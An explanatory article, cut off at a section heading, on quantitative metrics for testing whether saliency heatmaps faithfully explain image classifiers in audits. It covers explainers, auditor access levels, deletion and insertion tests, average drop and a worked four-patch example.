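# Quantitative explainability metrics for auditing computer vision models

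## How image models are explained and what an audit asks

Quantitative explainability metrics are numerical tests of the explanations that accompany a machine-learning model's outputs. In computer vision, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which scores each pixel or patch of the image by its importance to one output. For example, a clinic that buys software for reading skin photographs may receive a heatmap with every result, coloured red over the areas that supposedly drove the diagnosis. A separate procedure, the explainer, produces the heatmap and can misrepresent how the model reached its output. The metrics are meant to measure the size of this error. Few published audits have applied them to products on the market, so most of the evidence comes from research models and from synthetic tests in which the right answer is known beforehand.

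### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) describes the classifier as a function from that grid to a list of numbers, one per class. The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, and training adjusts their parameters, called weights, until the classifier labels most of the example images correctly. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small filters over the image to detect where simple patterns such as edges occur. Later layers combine these results into feature maps, which are coarser grids that respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes the tokens by weighted averaging.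 The weights in these averages are called attention.

The last layer yields one raw value per class, and a final step (softmax) converts the raw values into probabilities that sum to one. The score is the raw value or probability that the explanation is about. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred raw values for generating images typical of a class, because a procedure can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the raw values of the others. An explanation of the probability of melanoma may therefore partly explain why the model did not choose "harmless mole".

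### The main explainers

Most explainers, including most of those auditors encounter, are post hoc. They leave the trained model unchanged and estimate how much each part of a single image mattered to one output. Researchers call the result a saliency map, an attribution map or an importance map, and Akhtar treats the terms as synonyms. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people have named, such as an abnormal border, and then compute the label from those features alone.

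The oldest of the common methods uses input gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues computed it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, then drew its size as a heatmap. The maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A more serious problem is that gradients can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no importance, although x accounts for the entire output.

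Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and averages the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The results add up exactly to the difference between the model's scores for the two images, a property called completeness. The computation takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient calls. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero, even if the model relies on it, which is a problem when the object of interest is a dark lesion.

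Grad-CAM works on feature maps, normally those of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*). The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture, so a smooth overlay may rest on only 196 values. Grad-CAM is attractive because its maps depend on the class being explained. On a picture of a cat and a dog, it gave different maps for the two animals, while pixel-level gradient methods gave nearly identical ones.

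The simplest explainer for transformers is attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the content that each token carries forward unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. In an image model, the product estimates how much each patch contributed to the token from which the model computes its prediction. The original tests used text models. In a small model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural, rollout at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out single words, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. In a sentiment model, its correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, and Abnar and Zuidema urged caution about the method's simplifying assumptions. *Architecture-Aware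 Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) identifies a further limitation for auditing, which is that rollout is not specific to a class and so produces the same map whichever output it is meant to explain.

Unlike these four methods, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) does not need the model's internals. It hides random parts of the image many times, records the model's score each time, and gives each pixel the average score across the versions in which it was visible. In one of the paper's examples, a standard research network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. Methods of this kind are slow because each map requires many queries, and Akhtar warns that the rules of thumb they rely on can have unintended effects on the result.

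A counterfactual image explains a prediction by showing the smallest change to the picture that would flip it, as defined in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). A generative model usually produces the image. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used diffusion models to keep the changes realistic. This is difficult because invisible noise can often flip a classifier too, and people can learn nothing from it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore calls for changes that are visible and sparse, ideally one concept at a time. Counterfactuals can separate the effects of a lesion's colour, border and size, which a heatmap over the lesion cannot do. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI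 collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this idea to build an audit method for medical image software, with physicians naming the features that the generated images altered.

These procedures compute different quantities, so two of them can give conflicting results for the same image, and an auditor needs a reason to trust one over the other.

### Who audits, and with what access

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against claims, expectations or standards. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes a similar definition from a recent book on the subject. When an audit covers explanations, the claim may be a single line in a product manual, such as a statement that the coloured region shows the basis of the diagnosis. An audit can take place before release or when the system is already in use.

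Writers on auditing do not agree on what to call the people who do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish between internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) instead classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the company. A company carries out a first-party audit itself, while a contractual partner, or someone that partner hires, carries out a second-party audit, as when a public agency tests a system it is buying. Independent bodies carry out third-party audits against set standards, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it enters the market. The clinic with its skin software would be a second party under this scheme, but has no obvious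 place in Cen and Alur's.

There is disagreement about which checks count as audits. Diakopoulos would call a check by the product team an evaluation or an assurance exercise because the team isn't independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term "audit" for work with formal access to the system, which excludes most journalists and academics, however damaging their findings. For explanation metrics, the label matters less than what the tester was able to run, which depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) names the party that typically has each level.

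| What the auditor has | Usual name | Typical holder | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for images of the auditor's choice | Black-box | Outside regulator or researcher | RISE; counterfactuals found by trial and error |
| Outputs, logs and settings of the running system | Grey-box | Client running a bought-in model | The same, plus checks on real past cases |
| Gradients and activations through a controlled interface | De facto white-box | Outsider admitted by the developer | All six explainers |
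| The weights themselves | White-box | Developer | All six, plus altering or retraining the model |
| Training data, source code, documents | Outside-the-box | Developer | Tracing a fault to the data or a design decision |

Grey-box is the least precise of these terms. Casper and colleagues use it for any partial access to the internals, including activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to logs and settings but not the internals, and a client with that access cannot compute Grad-CAM. "Outputs only" also covers two situations. RISE uses a confidence score, but a product that displays only "refer" or "do not refer" gives its auditor much less information.

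Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper and colleagues argue that explainers limited to changing inputs and observing outputs are often misleading, and that access to gradients gives auditors more and better tools. Cen and Alur consider such black-box access the minimum every auditor should get. They argue that it yields evidence that is clearly about the system itself, allows the same test to be used on any architecture, and reveals no trade secrets, but they acknowledge that it is not always enough.

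Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each received. When the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internals. When the task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, access to the internals was decisive. Both experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, and neither was an audit of explanations. The second is still the closer analogy to one, because a test that hides image patches and measures the change in score depends on every answer being genuine.

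In practice, outsiders often get only minimal access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators of the leading general-purpose AI systems rarely if ever see model internals or training data, and that developers decide how much access to give. Makers of image software have similar secrets to protect, though the law may require some of them to give more access.

### Three questions that need separate answers

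Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, separate a technical matter, whether the information given describes the decision process accurately, from a psychological one, whether people can understand and use it. An audit of an image model has to add a question about the model itself. That makes three:

1. Does the explanation report what the model uses for this output? The name for this quality is faithfulness.
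2. Does the model use the right evidence?
3. Does the explanation help the person who reads it?

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cows by the grass around them. A heatmap highlighting the grass would be faithful, but it would not match a person's outline of the cow. Comparisons with such outlines measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would regard as the right evidence. They help answer the second question only if the heatmap is faithful. Otherwise, the explainer may have caused a poor match or produced a good one by chance.

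In skin images, a fault in the classifier is easily confused with a fault in the explainer. Many training photographs contain a ruler beside the lesion, and the ruler can become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being valid evidence for it. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, Bissoto and colleagues found that research classifiers trained on two public collections stayed accurate after the lesion was removed, which suggests the classifiers relied on rulers, ink marks, hair and frame borders. But *CAMEO* also reports that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights the ruler in one widely used dataset, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, a red patch over a ruler may reflect the explainer's response to edges rather than the classifier's use of the ruler. More generally,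 Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the model's errors from the explainer's errors and from the side effects of altering the image.

The third question remains open even when the first two have clear answers. A heatmap that faithfully highlights a ruler is useful to a dermatologist who notices the ruler and discounts the result, but of little use to one who takes any red area near the lesion as confirmation.

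### A four-patch example

A small artificial case makes these distinctions exact. It is a known-answer test: the formula is given, so nobody has to guess what evidence the model uses. Suppose that an image consists of four patches, a lesion A, a ruler B, and two pieces of background, C and D. Each patch counts 1 if it is present and 0 if someone has removed it. The model's score for melanoma is

score = 0.1 + 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.2·C

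The term max(A, B) equals 1 if either the lesion or the ruler is present. The full image scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. Removing only the lesion or only the ruler leaves the score at 0.9, because the other keeps the term at 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0.3. Patch C adds 0.2 in every combination, and patch D adds nothing. With all four patches removed, the score is 0.1.

The model uses A, B and C, but a dermatologist would accept only A as evidence. A heatmap that put all its weight on the lesion would look right to the dermatologist but leave out the ruler, which can produce the same 0.9 without a lesion. It is less obvious how a heatmap should divide credit between A and B, since the formula treats them identically and neither is necessary while the other is present. Real photographs add a complication that the formula avoids, because nobody can set a patch of skin to 0 without putting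 something else in its place.

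## Measuring faithfulness to the model

Faithfulness metrics check a heatmap against how the model's score changes when parts of the image change. The tester hides or restores patches, runs the model again and records the new score. In the formulas below, f(x) is the score for the full image, f(x∖S) is the score after removing a set of patches S, f(S) is the score when only S remains, and φ(j) is the heatmap's value for patch j. The class stays fixed, so if the model first answers "melanoma", the tester records the melanoma score in every later run. The developers tested these metrics on research models and synthetic images, not on products.

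### Removing and restoring patches in order

Pixel flipping is among the earliest of these tests. In its first form it switched black-or-white pixels one at a time, starting with those the heatmap rated highest, and tracked the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs by replacing small regions instead of single pixels. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

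AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)], summed over k = 0 to L

Here x_k is the image after the tester replaces the k highest-ranked regions, and L is the number of steps. The tester averages the result over all the test images. A heatmap gets a high AOPC when replacing the regions it ranks highest makes the score fall early.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on two research networks and three photograph collections, with 5,040 images from each. They filled regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, so the order of the rest had almost no influence on the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explainer that passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, performed best on all three collections. On one collection, plain gradients did worse than a random order. AOPC was also higher on the collection with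 less cluttered scenes, and in a separate experiment it rose as a network became more accurate during training. A vendor's AOPC therefore means little without the figure for a random order on the same model and images.

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE, carry the process through to the end. Deletion removes patches in order of claimed importance until nothing is left. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores patches in the same order. If s_k is the score after k of n patches, the trapezoid rule gives the area under either curve:

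area = 1/n · Σ (s_k + s_(k+1))/2, summed over k = 0 to n − 1

A good explanation has a low deletion area, because removing the top patches quickly lowers the score, and a high insertion area, because adding them quickly restores it. If deletion and AOPC use the same fill and continue until every patch is removed, they measure almost the same thing, since deletion uses the area below the score curve and AOPC uses the area above it.

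The deletion and insertion areas reflect the model's behavior under different conditions. Images in the early deletion steps are close to the real photograph, while those in the early insertion steps are close to the blank or blurred starting image, and the first few steps largely determine the result in both tests. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both conclude that deletion is the better test. Neither paper is a neutral source, because each proposes an explainer that RISE beats on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that spread-out heatmaps do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary evidence early, while sharper heatmaps do well on deletion.

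### The four-patch image under both tests

The four-patch image, with lesion A, ruler B and background C and D, allows an exact comparison:

score = 0.1 + 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.2·C

Suppose heatmap 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and heatmap 2 ranks them A, C, B, D. The scores after each step are as follows.

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
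| Deletion, heatmap 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, heatmap 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, heatmap 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Heatmap 1 scores better on deletion and heatmap 2 scores better on insertion. A better explainer could not remove this conflict, because no order achieves the best possible result on both tests. The lowest possible deletion area, 0.45, requires A and B in the first two places and C third, while the highest possible insertion area, 0.75, requires A or B first and C second. The example has no noise and no uncertainty about the model, so the disagreement comes entirely from what the two tests measure.

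### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Evidence is sufficient if it maintains the score without the rest of the image, and necessary if the score falls when only that evidence is removed. Patch A alone keeps the score at 0.7, but removing it from the full image does not change the score. The lesion and the ruler are each sufficient for most of the score, but neither is necessary.

A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the formula had min(A, B) in place of max(A, B), a high score would require both the lesion and the ruler. Removing either would cut the score from 0.9 to 0.3, and either one alone would give a score of only 0.1.

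Two metrics measure these properties directly. DeYoung and colleagues devised them for text, where the explanation is a selection of words, but they work equally well for a set S of top-ranked patches:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖S), higher is better

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S), lower is better

The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, because a low value means that the selected patches suffice. With the top two patches of each heatmap, comprehensiveness is 0.6 for heatmap 1 and 0.2 for heatmap 2. Sufficiency is 0.2 for heatmap 1 and 0 for heatmap 2, whose patches A and C reproduce the full score of 0.9. Comprehensiveness therefore favours heatmap 1 and sufficiency favours heatmap 2, which is the same conflict as between deletion and insertion, but measured at a single cut-off instead of along a curve.

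This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained models. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the model predicts correctly from the highlighted region and also from everything outside it. The heatmap scores poorly on deletion in this case, even though the region is one valid basis for the prediction.

The difference matters to an auditor looking for shortcuts. Heatmap 2 has the better insertion area because it ranks the ruler third, behind a piece of background. The ruler adds nothing to the score once the lesion is present, so ranking it low improves the insertion area. But a photograph with a ruler and no lesion would still score at least 0.7. The heatmap that ranks the ruler second does better on deletion.

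### Metrics that use the heatmap's values

Deletion and insertion depend only on how a heatmap ranks the patches. A heatmap that gives the lesion 90% of the total weight gets the same results as one that gives it 30%, if both rank the patches in the same order. Two other metrics use the heatmap values themselves.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness as a correlation. The tester fixes a number of patches, draws many random sets of that size, and for each set compares the total heatmap value with the drop in score when the set is removed:

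faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [Σ φ(j) for j in S, f(x) − f(x∖S)]

A heatmap scores well if its values rise and fall with the measured effects, whatever their absolute size. The paper warns that sampling may give an inaccurate estimate, since the tester tries only some of the sets. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM heatmap already has 19,110 possible pairs of cells, and larger sets are far more numerous.

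Infidelity is stricter. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats the heatmap as a set of numerical predictions and measures how wrong they are. If I is a random change subtracted from the image, then

infidelity = E[(Σ I(j)·φ(j) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

where E is the average over the changes, and lower is better. Doubling every heatmap value leaves the faithfulness correlation as it was but alters the infidelity.

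For any given distribution of changes, one can calculate the heatmap with the lowest infidelity. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the solution, which is ordinary least squares:

φ* = E[I·Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))]

In the four-patch image, removing one patch at a time produces drops of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. The heatmap with the lowest infidelity therefore gives 0.2 to background patch C and nothing to the lesion or the ruler. Its infidelity is exactly zero, yet a dermatologist would wrongly conclude from it that the model ignores both. If the tester removes patches two at a time, the best heatmap gives 0.2 each to the lesion and the ruler, 0.1 to C and −0.1 to D, even though D has no effect on the output. The model takes a max, so no four values can add up to the right drop for every pair. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows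 that many existing explainers each minimise infidelity for some kind of change, so the tester's choice of changes can determine which explainer scores best.

In the next table, both heatmaps use the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each in its own order. The table shows the results for all the metrics covered so far and for average drop, which the next part explains.

| Metric | Heatmap 1 | Heatmap 2 | Favours |
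|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| AOPC, all four patches (higher) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two (higher) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs (higher) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Infidelity, pairs (lower) | 0.113 | 0.120 | 1 |
| Insertion area (higher) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sufficiency, top two (lower) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average drop, top two kept (lower) | 22% | 0% | 2 |
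| Faithfulness correlation, single patches (higher) | −0.26 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Infidelity, single patches (lower) | 0.065 | 0.055 | 2 |

Each heatmap scores better in five rows. For both faithfulness correlation and infidelity, the better-scoring heatmap changes when the tester removes two patches together instead of one. An audit report that gives a faithfulness correlation without this set size omits a detail that can reverse the result.

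### Average drop and how a blank explanation beats it

Average drop is common in work on Grad-CAM and its relatives. It comes from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which reported 36.84% for the new method and 46.56% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tester multiplies the image by the heatmap, so that highlighted areas stay bright and the rest goes dark, and runs the model on the result. With o for the new score,

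average drop = max(0, f(x) − o)/f(x) · 100%, averaged over images

Lower values are better. A heatmap does well on this metric if it keeps enough of the image to maintain the model's score, so the metric is similar to sufficiency. A related metric, average increase, is the percentage of images for which the masked version scores higher than the original.

The formula for average drop doesn't penalise a heatmap for keeping too much of the image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a heatmap that equals 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left pixel, and so contains no information about the model. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with the research network VGG-16, its average drop was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the real explainers, and 66.42%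 for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM also had the best average increase, 45.51%, probably because changing one corner pixel raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and the metric counts every rise, however small. In the same experiment, Fake-CAM came last by a wide margin on deletion. On insertion it scored 35.70, better than Grad-CAM's 19.56, although on the other five networks it scored below every real explainer.

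Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined metric, ADCC, as a correction:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

Complexity is in effect the average value of the heatmap, so a heatmap that marks everything has the maximum complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and the one the same explainer produces for the masked image. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it falls close to zero when any one of its terms does. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no average drop, but its complexity is 100%, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100.

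The correction stops Fake-CAM but not a slightly more sophisticated fake. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a heatmap that was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this heatmap only dims it, which many classifiers tolerate. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, the heatmap's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real explainers. If dimming lowers the classifier's score by 10%, ADCC is 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9), or about 73 out of 100. Poppi and colleagues had found values between 70 and 79 for real explainers on three ResNet-family networks.

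Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replace average drop in the formula with ROAD. This metric removes the least important 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of pixels, does the same with the most important, and averages the difference between the resulting scores. The new combination, ARCC, gave low values to all the fakes they tried. It also had the highest correlation with known answers on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes pasted onto busy backgrounds, while average drop had the lowest of any metric tested. They treat the whole shape as the known answer because the backgrounds carry no information about the class. However, a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower against that answer.

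Other fixes keep average drop and add a second metric. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) adds the drop in score when the highlighted parts are suppressed instead of kept. A heatmap that marks nearly everything should do well on that too, since suppressing nearly everything ruins the score. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, recommend average gain, which measures how much the score rises after masking. A one-pixel change can't raise the score much, so average gain exposes Fake-CAM. Their results may include a real example of the same problem. For one concept bottleneck model, Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average drop of about 0.6% and an average increase of about 46%, which look excellent but are close to Fake-CAM's figures. The average gain was below 0.7%, compared with more than 13% for the model they propose. The heatmaps may have hidden very little, or the score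 may have hardly responded to masking, but average drop alone would have made the heatmaps look faithful.

Average drop is still used. *JAFAR* (2025), a method for sharpening a network's feature maps, reports it alongside average gain and ADCC. Published values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same denominator. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with the masked score as the denominator, which would change the 22% for heatmap 1 to 29%.

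### Three choices inside every metric

Average drop has a fault that can be repaired, but the conflict between deletion and insertion is a different kind of problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and one input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The four-patch image shows this for deletion and insertion. Shanklin and colleagues prove it for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using an artificial score on four on-off features and three candidate explanations, where each metric ranks a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers this score, so the result doesn't depend on an erratic model. Since one case is enough to satisfy the definition, showing that metrics are rank-non-equivalent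 doesn't establish how often they conflict on real images.

Their explanation is that every metric fixes three things:

faithfulness of e = A over ω [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

The first choice, ν, is the set of altered inputs that the tester compares with the original input. The second, ℓ, defines a favourable response. The third, A, combines the separate results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks all explanations exactly as the original metric does.

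Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for instance, both count a fall in the score as favourable, but comprehensiveness removes one set of patches while AOPC removes a growing series. Another of the eight, the prediction gap on important features, counts any change in the score, up or down. Removing a patch of skin that the model treats as evidence against melanoma raises the melanoma score, which lowers comprehensiveness but improves the prediction gap. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can give different results from the same comparisons, because infidelity averages squared errors and faithfulness correlation takes a correlation.

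Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why researchers choose differently. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might agree on the quantity but measure it with different amounts of error, or they might share a general idea and fill in its details differently. The paper argues for the third. A heatmap with a red patch over the lesion can mean that the score would fall without the lesion, that the lesion alone would support the score, or that the lesion matters more than the ruler. The heatmap's accuracy is defined only once someone has chosen which claim to test, and Shanklin and colleagues hold that the purpose of the explanation must justify that choice.

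The scores for the four-patch image are exact but still conflict, which is good evidence that measurement error doesn't fully explain the conflict. The image is weaker evidence against the idea that there are rival concepts of faithfulness. Someone who thinks a heatmap can be faithful only by virtue of the network's internal computation would reject all eight metrics. The paper's framework excludes such views, as well as tests that retrain the model. The paper also acknowledges that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, may concern measurement in one setting and purpose in another.

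Shanklin and colleagues test their proposal on credit decisions rather than images. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants a notice of the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by comparing the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and dividing the difference among the factors. Whether this is a good standard depends on what the notice is meant to explain, what the rules require it to disclose, and what the disclosure is for. All three considerations favour a reference profile near the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved.

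When factors act together, different purposes can call for different explanations. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either half of the combination would remove all 4 points, more than any other single correction, and the notice would not prompt an applicant whose credit use had been misreported to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. The lesion and the ruler interact in the same way. The paper doesn't say which method to use here, so in its own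 worked example the purpose of the explanation settles only one of the two questions.

### The case for one standard metric

Many researchers would prefer a single number. Poppi and colleagues complain that a set of metrics makes comparison cumbersome, and Singh and colleagues propose "a single robust metric", MSI. They have good reason to want one, because a vendor who can choose among ten metrics after seeing the results will probably find a favorable one, as the even split between the two heatmaps suggests.

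An auditor can combine tests that disagree into a single number. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives 0.25 for heatmap 1 and 0.20 for heatmap 2, which puts heatmap 1 ahead. ROAD, which has nearly this form, also ranks heatmap 1 higher. But this ranking depends on weighting the two areas equally. Doubling the weight on insertion gives both heatmaps a total of 0.95, and any greater weight puts heatmap 2 ahead.

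MSI is a more considered attempt. It rewards a highlighted region for supporting correct predictions and for leaving little useful evidence outside, then subtracts the share of the image that the region covers:

MSI = ½·[(Show − Rest) + (area under Show − area under Hide)] − share of image marked

Show is the accuracy with only the highlighted region visible, and Rest is the accuracy with only the remainder visible. The two areas summarize how accuracy changes as the tester narrows the highlighted region or deletes it from the top down. On a synthetic image of digits, two heatmaps had nearly equal insertion values, 0.981 and 0.986, though one marked about a quarter of the image and the other nearly nine tenths. Their MSI values were much further apart, at 0.617 and −0.019.

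MSI also does well on the four-patch image, if the score stands in for accuracy and the heatmaps either mark a patch or leave it unmarked. Marking A, B and C, the three patches the model uses, gives an MSI of 0.05, the highest of any selection. Marking only A and B, or only A and C, gives 0. But if C added 0.1 to the score instead of 0.2, the best selection would be A and B, even though the model would still use C. The formula weighs score against image area at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the model. Singh and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold for "highlighted" to whichever value maximises the final MSI, which adds another parameter to tune.

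Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that people often want to know why a model chose one class over another, for example a sports car over a convertible. The standard deletion metric tracks the score of only one class, so it doesn't show whether the removed region distinguished the two. Their alternative removes the regions that supposedly favoured class B over class A and tracks how the probability of A minus that of B changes. For skin images, "why melanoma?" and "why melanoma and not a harmless mole?" may well have different answers, and a heatmap could be faithful to one but not the other.

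Singh and colleagues themselves observe that what makes a good explanation depends on its use. This makes a single metric for all uses hard to justify, but a standard for one use is more plausible. If the manual for skin software states that the coloured region shows what the diagnosis depends on, deletion or comprehensiveness suits the claim, which is about necessity. Insertion or sufficiency is a better fit if the manual states that the region contains enough to support the diagnosis. An auditor who suspects that the model relies on a ruler needs both removal and isolation, since removal alone would miss the ruler in the four-patch image. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the assumptions behind every heatmap. For an audit, the claim, the metric and settings such as the set size should also be recorded before anyone sees the results.

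## How the method of removing pixels changes the score

When a tester removes a patch from a photograph, the choice of what replaces it (the fill) can affect the area under the deletion curve about as much as the choice of heatmap does. The evidence on fills comes from research models and a few synthetic tests, not from products.

### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to deletion and similar tests has three premises:

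1. A tester cannot take a patch out of a photograph without putting something in its place.
2. The resulting image may be unlike any image in the training data. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution.
3. A model's score on such an image may fall because the image is strange, even if the patch held no evidence.

If all three hold, a fall in the score doesn't show that the heatmap found something the model uses.

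The first premise is true of convolutional networks, whose sliding filters cannot skip removed pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) illustrate the other two in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and the network labeled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts they covered. It seems to have classified the pattern of black squares. In tests on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's wrong labels were unrelated to its original ones.

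In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network probably failed more because the images were unfamiliar than because information was missing.

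A fill can also raise the score. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) placed a black rectangle over part of a field in an aerial photograph, and the score for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38. In a deletion test, the first result would lower the rating of a heatmap that had correctly marked the field. Klotz and colleagues add that zero is not a neutral value in every kind of image. For instance, it has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

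Even when an auditor only wants to compare two heatmaps, the strangeness of blacked-out images can hide which one is better. Jain and colleagues tested explanations from LIME, which hides segments of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. On ResNet-50, blacking out the segments that LIME ranked highest changed the network's prediction about as often as blacking out random segments. LIME also relies on blacked-out images, so the result may reflect poor explanations as well as a poor test.

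### Retraining the model

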